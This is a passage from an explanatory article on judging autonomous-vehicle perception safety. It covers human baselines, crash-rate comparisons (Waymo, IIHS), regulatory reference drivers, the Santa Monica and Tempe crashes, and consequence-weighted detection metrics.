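The limits also apply only to images similar to those tested. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the tiny, blurry ones. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras and with pedestrians instead of cars. That is feasible, since 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each take less than 17 minutes of viewing time.

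Several of the same researchers later replaced the single limit with a comparison of people and models over the full range of visual change. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), Shen, Hu and colleagues tested 21 models and 7,718 people on 14 distortions. They plotted accuracy against visual change and scored each model by the share of the area under the human curve that its own curve also covered. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average person at every level of distortion. On images distorted with frost, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.52, which rose to 0.69 after further training on distorted images.

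No model matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. With one common kind of noise, the three best models overtook people only at a visual change above 0.85, where people can hardly recognise anything. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose best models did as well as the best people. However, the two studies tested different models and distortions, and Li and colleagues deliberately included images that are hard for people. The comparison depends on which distortions are tested, so a claim of human-level robustness means little without a list of them.

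### People also write the answer key

All these comparisons count errors against labels that people made, which limits how much better than people a model can appear. Suppose a test set has 1,000 labelled pedestrians, ten of which are really posters or statues. A perfect detector would ignore those ten and get a miss rate of 1.0%, which is worse than the 0.87% that Khan and colleagues reported. A detector that had learned to label posters and statues as pedestrians, as the annotators did, would score better.

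*Label Convergence*, published in 2024, treats disagreement between annotators as setting an upper bound on a detector's measurable accuracy. If annotators contradict each other about the same kind of object, no detector can agree with all of them.

Zhang and colleagues found false, missing and misplaced boxes in the original Caltech labels and made new labels. The measured miss rate of one leading detector then fell from 18.5% to 15.8%, although the detector had not changed. This drop of 2.7 points is three times the human miss rate. Some boxes in the new labels come from the human baseline, which probably makes the human miss rate look lower than it should.

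However, labels can be more accurate than one person's glance. The annotators who corrected Caltech's labels could watch the whole video, revise their work and compare it with the older labels. On a test track, the tester knows where the dummy pedestrian is, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. With labels like these, a test could show that a model is better than a person who sees one frame. But the accuracy of the labels limits how small a difference the test can measure, and Caltech's aren't nearly accurate enough to measure a difference of a hundredth of a point.

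### A picture is not a windscreen

A driver sees a moving scene, so a pedestrian who is hard to make out in one frame may become obvious when she takes a step. People who see the frames in random order lose that advantage. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* notes that the best method for heavily hidden pedestrians on the Caltech dataset used information from successive frames, and suggests that this information is important for detecting hidden and small pedestrians.

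People viewing the camera's images also see less detail than they would from the car. If a camera spreads 640 pixels, the width of a Caltech image, over a 40-degree field of view, each pixel covers 3.75 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). A person with normal vision can resolve about one arcminute, so they would see almost four times as finely from the car.

With that camera, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 50 pixels tall in the image at a distance of 31 m. Under the stopping calculation that Feifel and colleagues used for 30 km/h, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a slippery road would have to detect her from 44 m away. At that distance she is only 35 pixels tall, which is too small to be included in the comparison that ended in a tie.

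The usual reason for showing people only single frames is that the detector also works on single frames, so letting people watch video would measure the value of video instead of the quality of the detector. That is a good reason for researchers who want to improve detectors, but a carmaker's car also has a tracker that uses earlier frames. A carmaker's test should therefore show people the video at full resolution and compare their performance with the tracker's output.

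Laboratory conditions handicap people in some ways but help them in others. Someone paid to look for pedestrians isn't tired, checking a mirror or reading a message. The experiments therefore don't measure how well people see while driving, and it isn't obvious whether drivers do better or worse than the participants.

### Equal scores, different errors

Suppose a person and a model each miss nine pedestrians out of 1,000. The person's nine might all be in deep shadow, while four of the model's nine are in plain view. The miss rates are the same, but other people on the road will find the model's misses harder to predict. A pedestrian can guess that a driver may not see her in dark clothes at night, but she can't guess that a model has trouble with the way she is standing.

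Researchers measure the overlap with a quantity called error consistency, κ. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the model and a person are each right on 90% of images, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose each makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and 60 of those errors are on the same images. Both are then wrong on 60 images and right on 860, so they agree on 92%, and κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If they share only ten errors, κ is zero, although their accuracy is unchanged.

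*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors on distorted images match other people's errors more closely than they match almost any model's. People's accuracy also varied less than the models' across kinds of distortion. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the categories, while one network labelled almost every very noisy image a bottle.

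*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that pedestrian detectors missed people significantly more often when their legs were together or when they were seen from the side. People whose legs are together are often waiting at a crossing. The paper does not compare the detectors with humans, but a driver would have little difficulty seeing a person standing at the kerb in good light.

Two observers that make different errors can be useful together because, like independent sensors, they rarely both miss the same pedestrian. This helps a driver with an emergency braking system, but not a driverless car, which has no driver to see what the model missed.

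The developer of a driverless car can separately measure how often the model misses pedestrians that every person in the experiment found. This miss rate should be much lower than the overall rate, and each miss deserves an explanation. The developer still needs this measurement even if the model's average equals the human average.

### Sensors that see more than people

People can't see through dense fog or measure distance with a laser, so human eyesight would be an odd upper limit for a car with radar and lidar. The requirement from Hu and colleagues applies only up to the point where people begin to fail, so a model that detects nothing beyond it still complies, even if the radar would have picked up a stationary lorry.

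Hu and colleagues describe human performance as a minimum, and Zhang and colleagues expect detectors to surpass it eventually. This minimum is hard to apply to individual sensors, because there is no human performance on raw radar data to match. It makes more sense to compare what people see with the combined list of objects that the car's sensors produce. A camera that is worse than a person in the dark may be acceptable if lidar reliably detects the pedestrian, although lidar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one.

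### What a match can justify

Failing a human comparison is more informative than passing it. If people recognise a pedestrian in a fifth of a second and the model misses her, the developer can't argue that the image contained too little information. Such failures are a good reason to reject a model, collect more training data or keep the car out of the conditions that caused them. Measured human limits could also supply the data missing from Hawkins's fog requirement, which refers to a competent human driver but isn't based on tests of one.

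Passing the comparison with human eyesight doesn't establish what miss rate is tolerable. The human baseline of 0.88% is 880 times the hypothetical stop-sign target of 1 in 100,000. Lala assumed ten safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions. A driver who missed 0.88% of them would miss one about every 11 hours. Lala also assumed that every such miss is fatal, in which case drivers would kill people about 160,000 times as often as they do.

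Drivers avoid the misses people make on still images because they look again, notice movement, slow down when unsure and benefit from other road users' reactions. Matching people on still images covers none of this, so the developer still has to show that the rest of the car makes up for the model's misses.

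## Comparing the vehicle with a human driver

Most developers and regulators compare the whole car with a human driver, because the rest of the car can make up for some of the perception model's misses and the public cares about collisions. The data for this comparison are also better, since police have recorded human crashes for decades but nobody records how many pedestrians drivers overlook and don't hit.

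There are two ways to compare a self-driving car with a human driver. The first is to compare the fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. The second is to test whether the car responds to a specific dangerous situation, such as a child running into the road, at least as well as a reference driver, which is a model of how a human would respond. The two methods can give conflicting results, because a fleet that crashes far less often than people do might still hit a child whom any careful driver would have avoided.

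### Which driver the law has in mind

In 2017 a German government ethics commission wrote that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a requirement known as a positive risk balance. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says the German car industry has used it as its guide to acceptable safety ever since.

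The commission did not specify how good the human driver has to be. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) shows that later laws often do.

| Rule | Human baseline |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, for lane-keeping systems with a driver on standby | A competently and carefully driven car |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for cars that need no driver | A competently and carefully driven car |
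| German implementing regulation (2022) | The usual risk of local traffic in one passage, safer than human-driven cars in another |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | Careful and competent human drivers |

Manufacturers already need approval under the UN and EU rules to sell such cars in Europe. The UK act is only a framework, and the government had not issued the detailed rules when Nolte and colleagues reviewed it. The German regulation contradicts itself, and it also requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out a danger to life. Taken literally, that requirement would prohibit every automated car.

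The EU regulation also gives an indicative criterion of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. This rate is less than a fifth of the US death rate from which Lala derived his tolerable miss rates.

Crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message, so they do not give the crash rate of competent and careful drivers. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many miles people drive carefully, and no database contains that figure. A developer whose vehicle has to match a careful driver therefore needs a model of how such a driver behaves.

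### Modelling a careful driver

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and provides a model driver to determine which ones are preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver's reaction time starts once that car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The deceleration then rises to 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds.

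Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the car cutting in at 30 km/h, so the gap closes at 8.3 m/s. The gap shrinks by 9.6 m before the model driver brakes, by 4.5 m while the braking builds up and by another 2.4 m before the speeds match, about 17 m in total. If the gap is 20 m when timing starts, the collision is preventable and the automated car has to avoid it. If the gap is 12 m, the model driver would crash, so the automated car may crash too. A system that started braking after 0.4 seconds would need only about 10 m and could avoid that collision, but under this model the automated car doesn't have to react that quickly.

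The model driver also provides a time limit for perception, which a crash rate can't. If planning and brakes together need 0.3 seconds, the perception model has 0.85 seconds to report the car cutting in, or about eight frames at 10 frames a second. A filter that waits for three consecutive detections would meet that limit if the model starts detecting the movement promptly.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). According to techyes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance*, it models the response time and evasive action of a driver who is always sober and looking at the danger. Its reaction time varies, unlike the UN model's, because people respond sooner when a danger becomes obvious quickly. NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, who sometimes looks away.

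Comparison with a reference driver measures how well a vehicle responds to a conflict, but a good driver also avoids getting into one. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Much of the benefit in these simulations therefore came from avoiding conflicts, before reaction time mattered.

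### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way at 17 mph. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

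Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

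If both drivers brake at 0.774 g, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.3 m. The modelled human would therefore have started braking about 2.1 m later than the vehicle, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the initial speed of 17 mph and the braking, but don't include an impact speed or a comparison with a human. As of early September 2026, the board had not determined the probable cause.

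A lower speed would have helped more than a faster reaction. The speed limit where the girl crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square is 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her.

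Waymo's comparison seems to assume that the attentive human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful parent who saw a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have driven more slowly. NHTSA (2026) is therefore investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limits.

If Waymo's account is right, a perception test would count this encounter as a success, because the model detected the girl as soon as any part of her was visible. No confidence threshold would have let it detect her earlier. But there were other children and a crossing guard nearby, and a system that recognised them as signs of risk could have slowed down in advance. A requirement based only on how quickly the model detects a pedestrian in the car's path doesn't test for this kind of anticipation.

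### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo's most recent comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows crashes per million miles. The ranges in the last column are based on the number of Waymo crashes, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
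|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The range for serious-injury crashes is wide because Waymo's cars had only three, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

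These figures include every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's Phoenix figures, describes, for example, a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Counting such crashes avoids arguments about blame, but better perception could hardly have prevented some of Waymo's remaining crashes.

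Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers. It publishes the underlying data, and its crash reports come from a federal database, so outsiders can check the calculations.

To match the human benchmark to its own driving, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and annual mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that last step, the human rate would be 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

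The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. If they do less, the benchmark overstates the advantage. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports that Waymo has since studied how time and place affect crash risk.

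### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared the two groups differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents that operators of automated cars reported between 2021 and 2024. For each crash on a public road, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This removed minor scrapes that human drivers never report and left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

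Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities (95% interval 60% to 75%). The study is a preprint and relies on subjective judgements about the crash reports, but the researchers included doubtful cases, which makes Waymo's record look worse. They had to use Waymo's own mileage data, and they could not make the same comparison for its competitors because no other company published enough mileage data.

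The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues found. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts it serves.

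| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

Both analyses favour Waymo by a wide margin, but a disagreement this large about how often people crash would determine whether a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers appeared safer. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two Waymo crashes.

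Driverless cars also have an advantage in injury statistics unrelated to how they drive. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk. This can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is about as large.

### What crash rates can reveal about perception

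A crash rate measures perception together with everything else that affects the drive. Slow, cautious planning can prevent crashes despite mediocre perception, and poor planning can cause them even when perception is excellent. Remote staff affect the result too. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports. With a better perception model, the car might not have needed to ask.

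Perception could get much worse without a noticeable change in the crash rate. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers. If a missed detection caused one of the seven, and such misses became three times as common, the expected number over the same distance would rise to nine. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, and it would take hundreds of millions of miles to accumulate.

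The figures also combine many versions of the software, so a new perception model is credited with the record of earlier ones even if it makes different mistakes. Waymo says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before each release, using twelve criteria.

Rates for particular types of crash are more informative than the total. For example, a fleet that often brakes for false detections should be hit from behind unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars. The uncertainty interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the true rate could be about the same as for human-driven cars, but there is no sign that unnecessary braking causes many more of these crashes.

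Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. This is some evidence that the system as a whole rarely fails to respond to vehicles ahead. The same study gives much weaker evidence about cyclists. It recorded three crashes with them, a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by the benchmark.

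### Why fewer crashes may not be enough

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. One of their objections is that the result depends on which human drivers, cars and roads the benchmark includes. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A fleet that drove only on the safest type could therefore appear about five times as safe as the average driver on the most dangerous type without driving any better.

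Differences between the cars can also distort the comparison. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers have 100 crashes in ordinary cars and 70 in new cars with automatic emergency braking. If the automated system has 90 in the same new cars, it has 10% fewer crashes than the average driver but 29% more than a human in an equivalent car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety equipment makes up for the harm that the automation adds.

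This objection matters for systems with a small advantage over human drivers, but it doesn't explain Waymo's results. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars. Compared with only human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

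Koopman and Widen also object that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. They quote the example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the pedestrians who bear the extra risk don't benefit. There is no sign of such a transfer among the groups Waymo reports separately. Its injury crash rates were below the benchmark by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But police mileage data can't show whether the risk has increased for a smaller group, such as children outside schools.

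The remaining objection concerns negligence, which Koopman and Widen define as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. In their hypothetical example, automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. If a human driver killed a pedestrian this way, few people would excuse her because of her excellent record, and it's hard to see why the manufacturer should be treated more leniently.

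Negligent driving often causes no crash. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so the incident doesn't count toward the crash rate. But NHTSA has since opened a recall query into school-bus violations by the company's cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). For perception, the equivalent of negligence would be missing a pedestrian in plain view.

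A serious argument against adding such requirements is that, if automated cars already cause less harm, delaying them to eliminate their remaining faults leaves more of the driving to people, who crash more often. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised the idea of deploying the technology once it is 10% better than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, wants people to judge these cars by data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video".

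Waymo tests collision avoidance against NIEON before deployment and compares crash rates with those of human drivers afterward. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a collision that a careful driver would have avoided, which the low crash rate doesn't excuse. The investigators in Santa Monica can therefore ask why the car was going 17 mph without disputing the fleet's record over 271 million miles.

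Event-level tests can also reveal a danger before it affects the totals. Koopman and Widen point out that the same software drives every car in a fleet, so one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. The usual statistical intervals, including those in the table above, assume that crashes are independent. These intervals reflect the uncertainty in Waymo's record so far and do not account for the chance that a later update will make the software worse.

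### How much safer the public wants

People seem to demand more than a small improvement on human driving. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, in which automated cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable and about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

Whether Waymo meets the lower of these levels depends on which crashes are counted. The human crash rate is 3.2 times Waymo's for the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 5.6 times for injury crashes in Waymo's own comparison and about 19 times for serious ones. The ratio for serious crashes is based on three events, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 94, and none of the estimates reaches 100.

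Survey answers about an abstract level of risk may not predict how people react to an actual crash. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. One was Uber's fatal crash in 2018. In the other, a car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

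## When the criteria conflict

A developer who applies a confidence rule, a human benchmark and a limit on false detections may find that no confidence threshold satisfies all three. Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 candidate objects, of which 1,000 are real. A person viewing the same scenes misses 10 of the real ones, so the detector may miss at most 10. The developer also allows at most 100 false detections and requires at least 90% of accepted detections to be correct.

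| Confidence threshold | Misses | False detections | Share of accepted detections that are correct | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9,990 | 9% | Human benchmark |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 49% | None |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 95% | Confidence rule and false-detection limit |

No other threshold meets both criteria. At 0.5, the detector misses 20 objects, which is too many to match the person, so it would need a lower threshold. But every lower threshold produces at least 1,000 false detections, ten times the limit.

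The compromise threshold of 0.5 fails all three criteria. It still gives the lowest weighted total of errors of the three thresholds if a miss counts anywhere from about 12 to 470 times as much as a false detection, so a developer who sets the threshold by minimizing that total could easily choose it.

The conflict is typical because real objects are rare among the candidates. At a threshold of 0.1, the detector is wrong about only 0.1% of real objects and 1% of the rest. But there are 999 other candidates for every real object, so the false detections outnumber the correct ones by ten to one. If π is the share of candidates that are real, r is recall and f is the share of other candidates that the detector accepts, then

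precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the candidates were real, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 99% instead of 9%. When only one candidate in a thousand is real and recall is 99%, the detector must accept no more than about one in 9,000 of the other candidates to reach a precision of 90%.

Precision changes with the traffic, as does the share of emergency stops that are unnecessary. On a quieter road with 100 real objects per million candidates, a threshold of 0.9 would give 90 correct detections and about 50 false ones. Only about 64% of the detections would be correct, so the detector would fail the confidence rule it passed before.

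### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 350 feet (107 m) away and travelling at 44 mph. The table shows how the software classified her after that.

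| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
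| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman walking steadily across the road, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that wasn't moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of increase of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about hard braking. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another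 vehicle hit the test car from behind, though that also happens to cars that brake for good reason.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second delay left only 0.2 seconds to respond. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 39 mph.

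Without the delay, the car would have started to brake 1.2 seconds before the impact, but within Uber's braking limits it would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph. If the software had correctly predicted her path 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car could have stopped in time, because it was about 47 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within the same limits. Instead, the software classified her as a bicycle and expected her to continue along the next lane.

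The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

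Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

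After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept the Volvo system on and changed its software to retain an object's history when the classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the car could have responded faster without more unnecessary braking. However, Uber was by then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

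### Weighting errors by consequence

The changing classifications were dangerous in Tempe because the woman was about to enter the car's lane. If she had been walking along the pavement, they would probably have had no effect. A developer can therefore try to resolve the conflict by counting only the errors that matter, if it can identify them. In 2022, *MTBF Model for AVs* argued that there had been too little research on how perception errors lead to collisions. Several researchers have since proposed measures that weight each error by its likely consequences.

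Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of an error. For a phantom object at distance R, with the gap closing at speed Δv and a reaction time t of 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration is

a = Δv²/(2(R − Δv × t))

A car travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 20 m ahead would need to brake only gently, at 64/(2 × 17.6) = 1.8 m/s². Kaul and colleagues multiply the average deceleration by the time the phantom lasts, and call the phantom critical if the result is at least 2.5 m/s. A phantom that requires gentle braking for a long time can therefore score higher than one that requires hard braking briefly. In one recording, a phantom that required 1.5 m/s² for 24 frames scored almost twice as high as another that required 6.4 m/s² for three frames.

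They call a miss critical if the hardest braking it would have required is at least 4 m/s². By these limits, 65% to 93% of errors were not critical. The table shows their results for cars on nuScenes, with each object counted once, however many frames it lasted.

| System | Phantoms | Critical phantoms | Misses | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 36,239 | 4,816 | 3,252 | 696 |
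| CenterPoint (lidar) | 40,172 | 3,468 | 3,554 | 764 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 3,440 | 454 | 3,865 | 919 |

CenterPoint reports more phantoms than AB3DMOT but fewer critical ones, so weighting changes which of the two lidar systems looks better. Phantoms and misses still conflict after weighting, since BEVFusion has by far the fewest critical phantoms but the most critical misses. All three systems ran at a score threshold of 0.1, which is a different operating point for each, so some of this difference may come from the threshold rather than the models.

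The number of critical errors depends heavily on how the researchers decide whether a collision is possible. Their main check tests whether two vehicles could overlap within five seconds, given plausible accelerations and regardless of lanes. About 90% of the critical misses for cars on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, typically by more than 20 m. A stricter check that follows a single predicted path for each vehicle reduced the total critical misses for cars and trucks across all three systems from 2,946 to 47. But it can overlook collisions that would happen if a vehicle changed course.

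The phantom score also assumes that the car keeps its recorded speed however long it brakes. The highest value on nuScenes is a speed loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h), equivalent to 20 seconds of full braking. No car on the road goes that fast, so the score is useful for ranking phantoms but not for estimating how much a car would slow down. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

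*EPSM* also accounts for how badly someone could be hurt. For each object, it multiplies the urgency of a possible collision by its severity. Urgency rises from almost 0 when a collision between vehicles is four seconds away to almost 1 when it is one second away. Statistical models of injuries in real crashes provide the severity. The object with the highest score then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the object with the next highest counts four times as much.

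In the junction example, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the undetected car approaches. The F1 score stays high because it counts the miss the same whether the car is far away or about to collide. The scenario was chosen to illustrate this difference, and the detections came from a statistical model of a sensor, not from a real detector. The scores also depend on the weights of 16 and 4, which are design choices.

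In the injury model behind the score, a 49-year-old pedestrian has a 31% probability of death if a car hits her at 39 mph and 6% at 30 mph. By this estimate, earlier braking in Tempe could have greatly improved the woman's chances of survival even without preventing the collision. Uber gave up that benefit by ruling out hard braking when a collision was unavoidable.

*EPSM* would be less reliable at identifying the danger in Tempe. It treats a missed pedestrian as fully critical if the car is within the distance she could walk in four seconds, about 5.6 m. That distance doesn't depend on the car's speed, and a car at 44 mph covers it in 0.3 seconds. The object score also has no term for phantom objects, so a developer can't use it to check whether reducing misses has increased false braking.

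Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, focus on position errors. Standard benchmarks penalise a detection equally whether it places a stationary truck 1 m too close, which makes the car stop 1 m early, or 1 m too far away, which may make the car hit it. Liao and colleagues give a detection full marks only if its box covers the whole object as viewed from the car and is no farther away than the object.

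They tested nine detectors on nuScenes and found that a better benchmark score didn't necessarily mean a better safety score. BEVFusion, for example, did well on the standard measures but less well on theirs. In earlier simulations, the strength of the correlation with the car's collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for a safety-oriented score that combines their measure with the nuScenes benchmark score (1 would be perfect). This supports their measure, though a correlation across detectors in one simulation may not hold for other cars or roads.

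They also retrained a system that plans the car's path directly from sensor data, with a larger penalty for errors on the side of an object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its detection score on the benchmark also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have kept the version that collided more often. However, the tests used recorded drives, in which other road users couldn't react to the car.

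The measure assumes that boxes that are too large or too close do little harm. That is reasonable for a truck directly ahead, but if the truck is in the next lane, a box that is too wide can extend into the car's own lane and make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Applying the weights to all three criteria

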